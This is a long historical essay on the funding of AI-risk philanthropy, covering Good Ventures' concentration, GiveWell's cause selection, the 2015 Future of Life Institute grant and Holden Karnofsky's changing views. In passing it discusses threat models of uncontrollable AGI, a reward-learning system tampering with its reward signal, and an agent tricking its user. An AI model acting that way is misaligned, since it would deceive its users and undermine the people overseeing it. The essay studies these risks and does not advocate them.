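If four foundations each provide a quarter of a field's money, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of their shares, is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. If one provides 70% and the others 10% each, the index is 0.52. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would give the same concentration, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.9 in the second. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18.

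Good Ventures gave 53% of GiveWell's money moved in 2014, and that share alone added 0.28 (0.53 squared) to the index. GiveWell had about 9,300 donors that year, but almost all of them had shares so small that their squares add very little to it. The money was about as concentrated as if three or four donors had given equal amounts.

The index has an important weakness here, because it depends only on whose money it is. Everyone who contributed to GiveWell's money moved had, by definition, followed GiveWell's advice, so if one counts advisers instead of donors, the index is 1.

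### The 5% rule

By late 2015 the staff had to decide how much of the fortune to spend now. Good Ventures had asked for a recommendation on GiveWell's top charities, which could have used $100 million or more. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* recommended giving no more than 5% of the couple's available capital per year for the time being. The percentage would rise as the Open Philanthropy Project learned more and hired more people, until it was high enough to use up the money within the couple's lifetimes.

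Private foundations in the United States must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, so a donor who gives a smaller share than that is giving slowly by the standards of large foundations. This law had little direct effect on Tuna and Moskovitz, since most of their money was not in a foundation. But 5% was also roughly what they could expect to earn on their investments after inflation. A donor who earns 5% and gives away 5% ends the year with about as much as before, and so can put off deciding what to do with the rest.

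Five per cent of $8 billion is $400 million. The figure would have been $250 million on the $5 billion forecast for 2012 and $480 million on the 2016 estimate. GiveWell gave no dollar figure for the available capital, which may have differed from Forbes' estimates, and the rule didn't exist before 2015. Still, Good Ventures was far below any such limit in 2014, when its supporting organisation granted $34.3 million, about 0.4% of $8 billion.

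The limit made no difference in 2015 either. The staff recommended $44.4 million for the top charities. They first added up the needs they thought somebody had to meet, which came to $24.9 million, and then everything that was clearly worth funding and would also suit individual donors, which came to about $89 million. Good Ventures would pay for all of the first group or half of the second, whichever was more. The staff chose half because they did not want other donors to conclude that Good Ventures would always cover the rest. They then checked the total against the 5% budget, and it was still below the limit.

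A grant also had to look much better than giving the same amount in cash to extremely poor people. The staff assumed that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The average American had about 100 times the income of a family that GiveDirectly helped. A grant to benefit Americans therefore had to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar to beat cash.

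This test would have been hard to apply to AI risk, and a reader asked about that kind of cause in the comments. But the staff had made an exception for the first grants in a new field. If the main purpose of a grant was to learn, they saw no need to compare it with cash. So an early grant on AI risk would not have been held to a tight budget or a strict benchmark.

It would have had to compete for the staff's attention. They wrote that they were "short on time relative to funding," as they had been for years. According to GiveWell's review of 2012, in early 2013 it had one part-time and five full-time employees, three fewer full-time than it had hoped, and had made less progress on GiveWell Labs than it wanted. If Moskovitz had $5 billion at that point, there was about $1 billion for each full-time employee. By early 2015, with 18 employees and $8 billion, there was still more than $440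 million for each employee.

Good Ventures was also cautious about its own judgement. When it gave $2 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2012, it conceded that a foundation with so much money should look for riskier projects that could achieve more. But Good Ventures' *Year-End Grants to GiveWell’s Top Charities* (2012) argues that, for a new foundation with a lot to learn, mosquito nets, cash and deworming might do more good per dollar than the risky projects it could then find.

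The 5% rule for top charities lasted about a year. In 2016 Good Ventures began working with the Open Philanthropy Project to set a budget for these charities, based on Good Ventures' other priorities as well as its total giving.

### How small the AI-risk field was

The sums for AI risk in 2014 were tiny by comparison. MIRI had revenue of $1,237,557 that year. The Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2013, which also paid for work on other risks. Both figures come from a shallow investigation (a brief study of a possible cause) that Open Philanthropy published in 2015. It also lists three groups, at Cambridge, at Stanford and in Boston, that were too new to have useful accounts.

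MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together had about $2.2 million. Good Ventures gave ten times as much, $22.9 million, on GiveWell's advice in 2014, and its supporting organisation's grants came to fifteen times the $2.2 million. With a budget of $400 million a year, the couple could have paid for both MIRI and the institute with about two days' giving.

This made it easy for a single donor to dominate the field. Suppose other donors were providing $2.2 million a year and a newcomer added $10 million, the size of the gift Elon Musk announced in 2015. The newcomer would be providing 82% of the money, and the index would be at least 0.67. A donor would have to spend billions to reach a similar share in global health, where governments and the Gates Foundation are large funders.

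Both money and researchers were scarce in 2014, but more researchers may have been willing to do this work than the budgets suggest. When the Future of Life Institute, the Boston group that received Musk's gift, invited proposals in 2015, over 300 applicants requested a total of nearly $100 million. Applicants ask for more when there is money on offer, so not all of this would have been good work on AI risk. The whole amount was a quarter of what the 5% rule would have allowed the couple to give in one year.

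### Who pays for AI safety now?

Good Ventures has since grown to roughly the size its founders planned. The private foundation's assets rose from $27 million in June 2013 to $7.94 billion in June 2024, and it paid out $377 million in the year ending June 2024, nearly 5% of its assets. This money is now legally committed to charity, unlike most of the fortune in 2014. Moskovitz also still had about $10.2 billion in April 2026, according to a Forbes estimate cited in WageIndicator's *Dustin Moskovitz* (2026).

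Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, its largest total so far. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that more than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures supplied about four-fifths. Its share was probably about 85% in 2024, since total giving grew by more than half in 2025 and the amount from other donors more than doubled.

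New donors have slightly reduced Good Ventures' share of Coefficient Giving's funding. But the couple's giving also rose, from perhaps $550 million to about $800 million, and Berger writes that Good Ventures is eager to give even faster. GiveWell says Coefficient Giving renewed its commitment to GiveWell partly because Good Ventures' available assets had increased.

The share of AI-safety philanthropy that comes from Coefficient Giving is harder to estimate. *Longtermist Funders*, a page on the partly automated reference site Longterm Wiki, puts it at about 55%, or $65 million a year. The next largest funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with about 25%, or $30 million. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early donor to MIRI. The estimate for the fund is fairly reliable, because *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* goes through the 89 organisations the fund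 recommended in 2025 and finds that AI received 86% of about $34 million.

The figure for Coefficient Giving is less reliable. Longterm Wiki counts $336 million in AI-safety grants since 2014, while the Associated Press reported more than $580 million in 2025, possibly because it used a broader definition. Coefficient Giving also makes some unpublished grants, and the survey in *AI safety funder bulletin* relies on published ones. If the $65 million annual figure is too low by the ratio between the two totals, and the other funders' figures are right, Coefficient Giving's share is closer to 68%.

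By a reasonable estimate, Coefficient Giving supplies between half and two-thirds of philanthropic money for AI safety. Good Ventures pays for four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's grants overall. If the same proportion holds for AI grants, the couple's share of philanthropic money for AI safety is between about 40% and 53%. These figures exclude spending by AI companies and governments.

Longterm Wiki's shares put the field's index between 0.37 and 0.41, depending on whether the remaining 20% of the funding comes from many small funders or a single large one. This is about as concentrated as a field with two and a half equal funders.

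The field still depends less on one donor than a tiny field would. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by an industry group. The commitments are more than thirteen times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had between them in 2013–2014. FAR.AI would presumably survive if one of its funders left.

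### Anthropic's new donors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could change these proportions more than anything since the creation of Good Ventures. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is fourteen times what the Good Ventures Foundation held in 2024. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at KSL's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion. Many employees have also become rich.

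Very little of this money has reached charities. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, though at least one co-founder planned to donate within weeks of the listing. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare also hope to receive money. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the reporter that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

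Anthropic's co-founders might start giving slowly, as Tuna and Moskovitz did. In 2014, the couple's main grantmaking body gave about 0.4% of Moskovitz's estimated wealth. If the co-founders started at the same rate, they would give about $480 million a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be $48 million, not far below Longterm Wiki's figure for Coefficient Giving.

More money from other donors would reduce the couple's share, but it wouldn't necessarily make the field less concentrated. If one new fund gave $200 million a year to AI safety and everyone else gave the same as before, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 55% to about 20%, but the new fund would have 63%, and the concentration index would rise from about 0.37 to 0.45. If a hundred new donors gave $2 million each instead, the index would fall below 0.06, though decisions could still be concentrated if they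 all hired the same adviser.

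## How were causes chosen, and how did AI risk become one?

GiveWell's staff began looking beyond proven charities nine months before they announced the partnership with Good Ventures. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) set aside about a quarter of the coming year's research time for a new branch of GiveWell that would consider giving opportunities in any form or sector. Donors had already pledged at least $1 million to it without knowing what the money would pay for, because they trusted GiveWell to find something good.

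Before the pledge, GiveWell had never been able to tell a charity how much money a recommendation would bring, so it could only recommend groups that could use almost any amount. With $1 million promised in advance, the staff could offer to pay for a whole project.

They also wanted to be useful to richer donors. Four days later, in *Why GiveWell Labs?*, Karnofsky (2011) explained that most of the money GiveWell influenced came from its largest donors, but its research suited people who gave less than $1 million a year. He named no one, though Tuna had joined GiveWell's board five months earlier.

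In the same post he argued that a donor's choice of sector might matter more than anything else, and that guessing at one and sticking with it was dangerous. Medical research for poor countries, for example, might have been an excellent choice until the Gates Foundation began trying to fund the best of it. But he still imagined that GiveWell would find people with good ideas, give them money and have little need to become expert in any field.

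### From projects to causes

By May 2012 Karnofsky was calling the process of choosing causes "strategic cause selection." A philanthropist would list every cause they might work on, then choose by the likely impact and by how little other philanthropists were investing. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, believed that no established philanthropist did this explicitly. The staff had gone through the programmes of 82 foundations and found two working on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats and, climate change aside, none on any other global catastrophic risk. Such risks became one of GiveWell Labs' four priorities, though Karnofsky did not mention AI. The other three were global health, scientific research and "meta-research", which meant improving the incentives of academics.

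The work went slowly. In its plan for 2013, GiveWell guessed that the best opportunities lay outside its traditional research, but in April Karnofsky (2013) admitted in *GiveWell Labs Update* that the staff had spent less time on GiveWell Labs than they had hoped. Good Ventures had made grants alongside large foundations, such as $1 million for a Gates Foundation project. The staff had found these grants hard to judge both before and after the money was spent, and the case for them rested largely on the other foundation's opinion.

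Experiences like this persuaded them to compare causes instead of projects. GiveWell (2013) announced the change in May. One reason for it was that evaluating the people and organisations within one cause takes overlapping knowledge. Someone who has learned about malaria can judge the next malaria project more quickly, but that knowledge is little help with a project on open science.

The staff had other reasons too. When they looked at projects in unfamiliar fields, their opinions changed sharply with each new fact. They knew the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, very well, but still had to survey the other funders before they could make sense of its finances. Their search for charities had also taught them that good projects often don't exist until a funder commits to a field. Finally, nearly every large foundation already organised its giving by cause.

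Within two years Karnofsky had given up the light approach. The staff now expected to choose a field, stay in it for several years and advise a donor to hire specialists. This made AI risk a more plausible candidate, because a field without strong organisations could now qualify if the problem was serious and money could help to build some.

### Three tests and a ladder

Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* sets out the three tests that the staff came to use:

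- **Importance** is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, and how much good a major success would do.
- **Neglectedness** is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially large philanthropists. Early posts called this "crowdedness", so a neglected cause was an uncrowded one.
- **Tractability** is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress.

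The staff did not combine the three into a score. They expected to make difficult judgements that they might not agree on even among themselves, and they didn't want to delay promising work while they developed a formal system.

They investigated causes in stages. In August 2013 Karnofsky described the process on a call with several people in the effective altruism movement, which jefftk (2013) transcribed in *Flow Through Effects Conversation*. A shallow investigation took about 20 hours and involved talking to two or three experts and reading whatever they sent. In a medium-depth one, the staff asked about 30 people much the same questions over several months. Karnofsky said that before a shallow investigation the staff knew about as much as someone who had read one magazine article.

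Some others on the call wanted GiveWell to put more work into the very long-run effects of giving. Karnofsky agreed that these were important but doubted that anyone could learn much about them. He didn't expect to drop a promising, uncrowded cause because of a rough calculation about effects thousands of years away. His favourite question at that stage was how crowded a cause was, because a few phone calls could answer it.

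A "deep dive" followed the medium stage and would probably include grants. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, proposed spending around $100,000 at a time on projects that the staff had not thoroughly vetted, to see what they could learn. Fifty such grants would cost $5 million, less than 1% of what Good Ventures expected to give away in its founders' lifetimes. Because staff time was so short, he thought it wasteful to investigate every small grant in depth.

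The final stage in choosing a cause was to commit to it. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *GiveWell Labs* in March that this would probably mean at least one person spending much of their time on the cause for several years, with $5–30 million a year available for grants. Even the lower figure was more than twice the combined budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. He hoped to commit to one to three causes in US policy and one to three among global catastrophic risks by the end of 2014, but he called this a "stretch goal" that the staff might well miss.

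How deeply GiveWell's staff had investigated a cause was only a rough guide to how highly they rated it, because they often chose causes they already knew something about or could learn about quickly. In September 2013 GiveWell (2013) named seven candidates for deep investigation, which did not include AI: labour mobility, geoengineering research, criminal justice reform, factory farming, open science, malaria control and the history of philanthropy.

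A reader, Peter Hurford, asked about this in the comments that December. He knew Karnofsky had doubts about MIRI, but he thought controlling AI could be an important problem even if no outstanding organisation was working on it. He also pointed out that the cause was popular among effective altruists. Karnofsky replied that the staff planned to look into it "fairly soon", and that their priorities depended partly on how easily they could learn about a subject.

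### Catastrophic risks under the three tests

In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (June 2014) applied the tests to global catastrophic risks as a group. They did well on importance, particularly for anyone who gives weight to future generations. They also did well on crowdedness, because people who aren't born yet can't vote or lobby, and the benefits to people alive now are spread so thinly that no group has much reason to campaign for them. They were weakest on tractability, because such disasters are so rare that a funder could hardly tell whether it was making them less likely. Berger tentatively judged that the importance of these risks and the lack of crowding outweighed this weakness.

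He then argued that people should worry less about natural disasters than about those that humans might cause. Suppose that humanity had always faced a random 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years. Our species is several hundred thousand years old, so it has lived through about 30 such periods, and its chance of surviving them all would have been

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. Since humans are still here, the natural risk was probably lower. To have had an even chance of lasting that long, they would have needed a risk of no more than about 2.3% per 10,000 years, which is about 0.02% per century. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology, by contrast, are only decades old, and a long history of survival without them can't show that they are safe.

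Berger acknowledged that the argument has a flaw. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so anyone who does it will find that humanity survived. The argument is also about extinction, whereas his definition of a global catastrophic risk included a severe and lasting slowdown in human progress. Humanity's long survival is weaker evidence about disasters that most people would live through.

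But estimates for particular natural risks supported the same conclusion. The US National Research Council put the chance of an asteroid impact that could cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000 per year, or 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had already tracked 93% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of those would hit in the next few centuries. The untracked 7% left a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per century. Enormous volcanic eruptions were more worrying, with a chance of up to 1% per century, but nobody knew how to prevent one.

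Berger thought the leading human-made risks might have a 1% or greater chance of causing extreme harm in the next 50–100 years. That is about a thousand times the asteroid figure, but it was a guess about something that had never happened, and he said the chance was very hard to quantify. Nuclear weapons could have done comparable damage, but philanthropists were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on that problem. He ranked three other causes in the order he would have chosen them that day.

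Biosecurity came first. It covered ordinary pandemics, already a danger, and engineered ones, which might become a worse danger. The US government had spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation working on it, at a fairly low level. Geoengineering came second, which meant studying ways to cool the planet, such as reflecting sunlight, and working out who should be allowed to use them. The field received about $10 million a year worldwide, mostly from governments. Some critics feared that the research would weaken efforts to cut emissions, though Berger thought this fairly unlikely.

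AI was third. Berger was not confident it belonged above some of the causes he had left out. He guessed it would get less money than the other two, if the project took it up at all.

### A disagreement in public

AI was also the cause the staff had studied least. According to Open Philanthropy, they had interviewed three senior computer scientists earlier that year, Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, but had not yet published an investigation. The interviews fit the approach Berger described to Katja Grace, a research assistant at MIRI, in March 2014. He said that with a subject like AI he would usually start by collecting the views of credible people instead of trying to settle the arguments himself. He wanted to know what would happen if Yudkowsky sat down with distinguished AI researchers and tried to convince them.

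In June, Berger had the impression that most academic researchers did not see powerful autonomous AI as a substantial risk. He was inclined to defer to them, but he had not seen any credible AI researchers publish a rigorous assessment that justified their lack of concern. He thought it might be worth paying for one, even if it showed that the researchers were right.

In a note on the same post, Karnofsky said he found the cause more promising than Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree," because he thought the stakes could justify the work even if it had a low chance of making a difference. He wanted to find out whether experts were inactive because they had good reason to think nothing needed doing yet, or were neglecting something useful. He guessed the latter, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

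So Berger and Karnofsky agreed on roughly what most experts thought but disagreed about how much weight to give it. The three tests couldn't settle this, because a funder who defers to the experts will give AI a low score for importance, while one who suspects that the experts haven't looked into it will take their silence as a sign that the problem is neglected.

Berger wrote that most of the people the staff could find who compared different catastrophic risks had ties to effective altruism, a movement already interested in these risks. This gave the staff another reason to be careful about whose views they heard. Mainstream computer scientists were a useful check on that group's views, but only if they had thought about AI risk.

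The project was unusually open in publishing the disagreement. The original version of GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* did not commit anyone to its ranking. Although "we" in the post means GiveWell and Good Ventures together, Berger gave the ranking as his own and warned that other staff might disagree.

Four months later AI ranked no higher, and perhaps lower. In *Update on Open Philanthropy Project*, Karnofsky (2014) listed biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders among global catastrophic risks, and AI as one of several "potential contenders" that the staff were still investigating. By then Berger, whose doubts about AI were the most clearly stated, was working only on US policy, and Lempel was taking over catastrophic risks. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, would join full time in December.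 Karnofsky did not connect any of these changes with the disagreement over AI, and they came as the project was growing and dividing up its work.

At the end of 2014, the project had not yet chosen AI risk as a cause. It had no specialist or budget for AI risk, and the staff had missed their deadline for committing to causes in this category.

### The conference in Puerto Rico

By this time the staff had paused their work on AI, apart from keeping up with important new publications. They had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments for concern, but decided to wait when they learned that the Future of Life Institute was planning a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Lempel attended on the project's behalf with Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who was one of its scientific advisers.

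After the conference, the institute released an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and many prominent researchers signed it. Musk then announced his $10 million gift. In March, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference "a major update" and described AI risk as highly important and worthy of investment. Musk's gift had made the staff unsure how crowded the field was.

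It is less clear what the letter showed about researchers' opinions, because the staff did not know how many signatories were worried about losing control of advanced AI and how many simply wanted safer software. Open Philanthropy argued that if the signatories were worried, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they weren't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason to prepare, since the people best placed to examine the risk were perhaps failing to do so. On this reasoning the letter supported the cause either way, which makes it fairly weak evidence of what the experts believed. A good rebuttal could still have counted against the cause, but the staff had looked for one and were not convinced by what they found.

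In the March update, the staff's highest priority among catastrophic risks was to hire someone for biosecurity. AI was in the group below, with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms (bursts of solar activity that can damage power grids) and work that addressed several risks at once.

AI joined the list of priorities just as listing a cause came to require much less commitment from the project. A year earlier, they had planned to pick one to three causes in each category and commit staff and millions of dollars to each. Now they had a longer list and would act wherever they found an especially good grant or person to hire. They thought this met the spirit of their 2014 goal, about a month late.

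This may explain why two later accounts of the March decision differ. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (August 2015), the staff wrote that they had identified AI risk as a priority cause in March. A few weeks later, in *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, Karnofsky (2015) wrote that in March they had not yet determined how to prioritise it. Both can be true if AI was on the list but the staff had not decided how much time or money to give it.

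### A grant beside Musk's money

The Future of Life Institute invited researchers to compete for about $6 million of Musk's gift, which gave the project's staff something to fund. The staff followed the competition closely from the start. Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with help from Amodei, by then one of the project's technical advisers, and they concluded that the institute would have to turn down several promising proposals. Around May the staff told the institute to expect at least $1 million more, and in late June they attended the meeting where a review panel made the final choices.

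The grant was $1,186,000, and Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates it to August 2015. It made up about a sixth of the money available for the 37 winning projects. The staff chose the amount so that the institute could fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

The money was also more flexible than Musk's, which the institute had to pay out at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects could not use the money for later years, so funding them would have left part of the $6 million unspent. The staff persuaded some applicants to spread their work over a longer period, and the new grant helped pay for the rest.

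They thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded the additional projects without them, though some of those projects might have found money elsewhere. They also cared about the competition itself, which they considered the first to seek mainstream academic research on AI safety. If good researchers had applied and been rejected for lack of money, they might not have tried again.

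GiveWell disclosed many personal connections. Beckstead, who took part in the decisions, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition. Beckstead was also a trustee of an organisation on whose behalf two of the proposals were submitted. MIRI had submitted two proposals, and its former director now worked for GiveWell. An outside panel chose the winners, which limited how much these ties could affect any single award but did not make the decision to enter the field any more independent.

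Karnofsky later thought the staff had spent too long on the grant and should have used some of that time to look for a biosecurity specialist. They had also aimed that spring to get close to at least one "big bet", meaning a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more, and this grant was less than a quarter of that size. But the work changed their view of the field, which in March they had thought too thin to need a full-time specialist. By September they saw it growing quickly, had raised its priority and were paying a contractor to study it in more depth.

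The public saw much of the reasoning late. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the write-up of the shallow investigation, appeared in August 2015. A shallow investigation was nominally an early stage in choosing causes, but this write-up appeared five months after the staff had put AI on their list of priorities and in the same month as the grant. The staff had openly put investigating ahead of writing, so they had done much of the work earlier, but outsiders had little chance to criticise the full case before the project acted on it.

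### A major priority

The contractor was Dewey, whom the project later hired as its programme officer for AI risk, according to Open Philanthropy. In March 2016 Good Ventures gave the Future of Life Institute another $100,000 for general support. In its account of that grant, Open Philanthropy called AI risk one of its focus areas, its term for its highest-priority causes.

On 29 April, Karnofsky (2016) formally announced in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. Dewey would work on it full time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each give it a significant part of their time. That would leave the two of them less time to look for other causes, which mattered because the team was so small. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but he set no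 target for AI. He wanted to prepare for larger grants later.

A week later, Karnofsky published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which made the case for the cause using the three tests. He saw at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Few organisations were working to reduce the risks, and their staff had little contact with mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, and he still rated it only "reasonable". But he now thought that researchers could make progress straight away on some technical problems, such as how to stop a system that learns from rewards from tampering with its reward signal.

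This time the staff sought out critics. They asked 35 AI researchers to talk and had spoken to 25 by early May. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, though most had not spent much time on the question. A few well-known researchers who the staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards people who were sympathetic or at least curious. Karnofsky also worried that the project might be in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists, and promised a formal review after about a year.

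The tests structured the decision but had no fixed weights, so a great deal depended on the people applying them. In 2016 Karnofsky let very high importance make up for doubtful tractability, much as Berger had done in 2014 for catastrophic risks in general. Karnofsky wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) that the project had deliberately designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

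The project made its first large grant later that year. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the project gave $5.5 million to help start a research centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, one of the three computer scientists the staff had interviewed in early 2014. The grant was more than four times as large as the one to the Future of Life Institute, and would have counted as a big bet under the staff's 2015 definition.

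## What changed Holden Karnofsky's mind about AI risk?

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and he took about seven years to accept it as a reason to spend money. He explained the change in a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His account can be checked against records from the time: a blog post from 2010, notes from two conversations in 2011, a long critique from 2012 and a transcript from 2014. These mostly support his account, though in a few places they show a less tidy change of mind than he described.

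### Interested but not persuaded

The people who introduced Karnofsky to the subject included Michael Vassar, who was president of the Singularity Institute by 2010, and Carl Shulman, who was working with it by 2011. Both belonged to a circle of readers and writers around two rationality blogs, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong. That circle later became part of effective altruism. According to the Open Philanthropy essay, Karnofsky found the topic fascinating and accepted its basic logic. Extremely powerful AI seemed possible, it might transform society, and he saw no reason to assume that its aims would match human ones. But he felt unqualified to judge the details, and he noticed that nobody with obviously relevant expertise endorsed the institute. He also thought its staff had unrealistic plans, since they took seriously the possibility that they would build a human-level AI themselves, well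 ahead of everyone else.

The earliest substantial record from the time is a short post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend its conference that year and was open to changing his mind in either direction. (In 2016 he remembered going to the 2011 conference, so he either went later than planned, went twice or got the year wrong.)

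Karnofsky already believed by 2010 that AI might be dangerous, so nobody had to persuade him of that. He doubted that a donor, or this institute in particular, could do anything useful about it.

In the comments that August he debated the point with Nick Beckstead, who joined the project's staff four years later. Beckstead started from voting. In some American swing states, one vote had roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people think that makes voting absurd. Suppose some effort had the same chance of lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. On average it would lower the risk by

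0.0000001 × 0.01 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. With about 7 billion people alive, that is worth seven lives, before counting any future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations might achieve as much.

Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert even a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. He objected to giving money when nobody could estimate the probability and the only argument was that the stakes were enormous. He called this "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic if you refuse. You would be foolish to pay, even though you can't prove that the threat is empty.

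In February 2011, around the time GiveWell's staff began thinking about GiveWell Labs, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. He told them that he agreed with many of their most controversial views (Karnofsky 2011). But among the people he thought should know better than he did, the famous ones mostly ignored the institute, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with it for the same reasons he did. He wanted to see patents, publications or commercial products that would show its staff had rare abilities.

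They pointed to two impressive supporters. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, had given $250,000 of the $500,000–700,000 the institute had raised in the past year. Jaan Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had found nobody. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might help change his own mind.

Later that year, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed a remark by Moshe Looks, whom Tallinn described as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had said that developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Karnofsky had been asking for this kind of endorsement, but it was a single conference comment passed on by one of the institute's donors. Tallinn also wanted more research on safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly.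 Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usefully design such tools so early, and some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

### The critique of May 2012

On 11 May 2012, seven weeks before GiveWell announced its partnership with Good Ventures, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He published the critique on Less Wrong, by then a busy forum where many of the institute's supporters would see it. Tuna, Hassenfeld, Beckstead and Amodei were among those who had commented on a draft.

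Karnofsky began by setting out the institute's argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) as he understood it. He defined AGI as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The argument also used the concept of a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes so that a machine can pursue the highest-scoring ones.

| The institute's argument, in Karnofsky's summary | His response in 2012 |
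|---|---|
| Somebody may create AGI in the next 20–100 years. | It might not come soon enough to matter, but this doubt alone would not have put him off. |
| The AGI will probably have a utility function and try to maximise it. | Programmers could build it as a tool that only gives information. |
| It will be powerful enough to reshape the world, and humans won't be able to stop it. | This is unclear, and it might prefer to negotiate with humans. |
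| Its utility function must therefore be "Friendly", meaning reasonably compatible with what humans want. | The distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals will more than likely turn out to be irrelevant. |
| Without great care it will be Unfriendly, because humans value only a tiny part of what is possible. | Programmers often judge a system's intelligence by how helpful it is, so they may make it Friendly without a special theory. |
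| Somebody must therefore develop a theory of Friendliness before the first AGI exists. | An AGI built on such a theory would still be extremely dangerous. |

Karnofsky imagined the institute building an AGI with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checking the argument. He still thought the chance of disaster was over 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that codes are secure, and they still find that a proof was wrong or that it proved the wrong thing. An AGI's builders could not learn from a first failure.

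He also saw a more than 90% chance that the idea of Friendly goals would end up looking irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless, because the scenario required too many uncertain things to happen in one particular way. To illustrate with invented figures, if a scenario needs five developments and each has a 60% chance once the previous ones have occurred, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. He thought specialised software might also change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless.

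He did not calculate either figure, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first. Taken literally, the figures make a donation to the institute a poor bet, because its theory would probably be irrelevant and, even if relevant, would probably fail.

In the same post, Karnofsky still called reducing global catastrophic risks a relatively promising area. He argued that donors who cared about extinction should not support an organisation just because nobody else was working on the problem. They could put their money in a fund for reducing that risk and wait for something better.

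### Tools and agents

Most of the argument that followed was about the distinction between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. The software has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver. He described the two kinds of program like this:

- **A tool** calculates which action would do most to maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and then shows the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives.
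- **An agent** makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this and that people should therefore expect AGI to work the same way. He thought such a tool would be much safer and that people could use it to help design a safe agent, which would make earlier theories unnecessary. He was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing about this possibility, and he suspected that its focus on building Friendly agents was making a catastrophe more likely.

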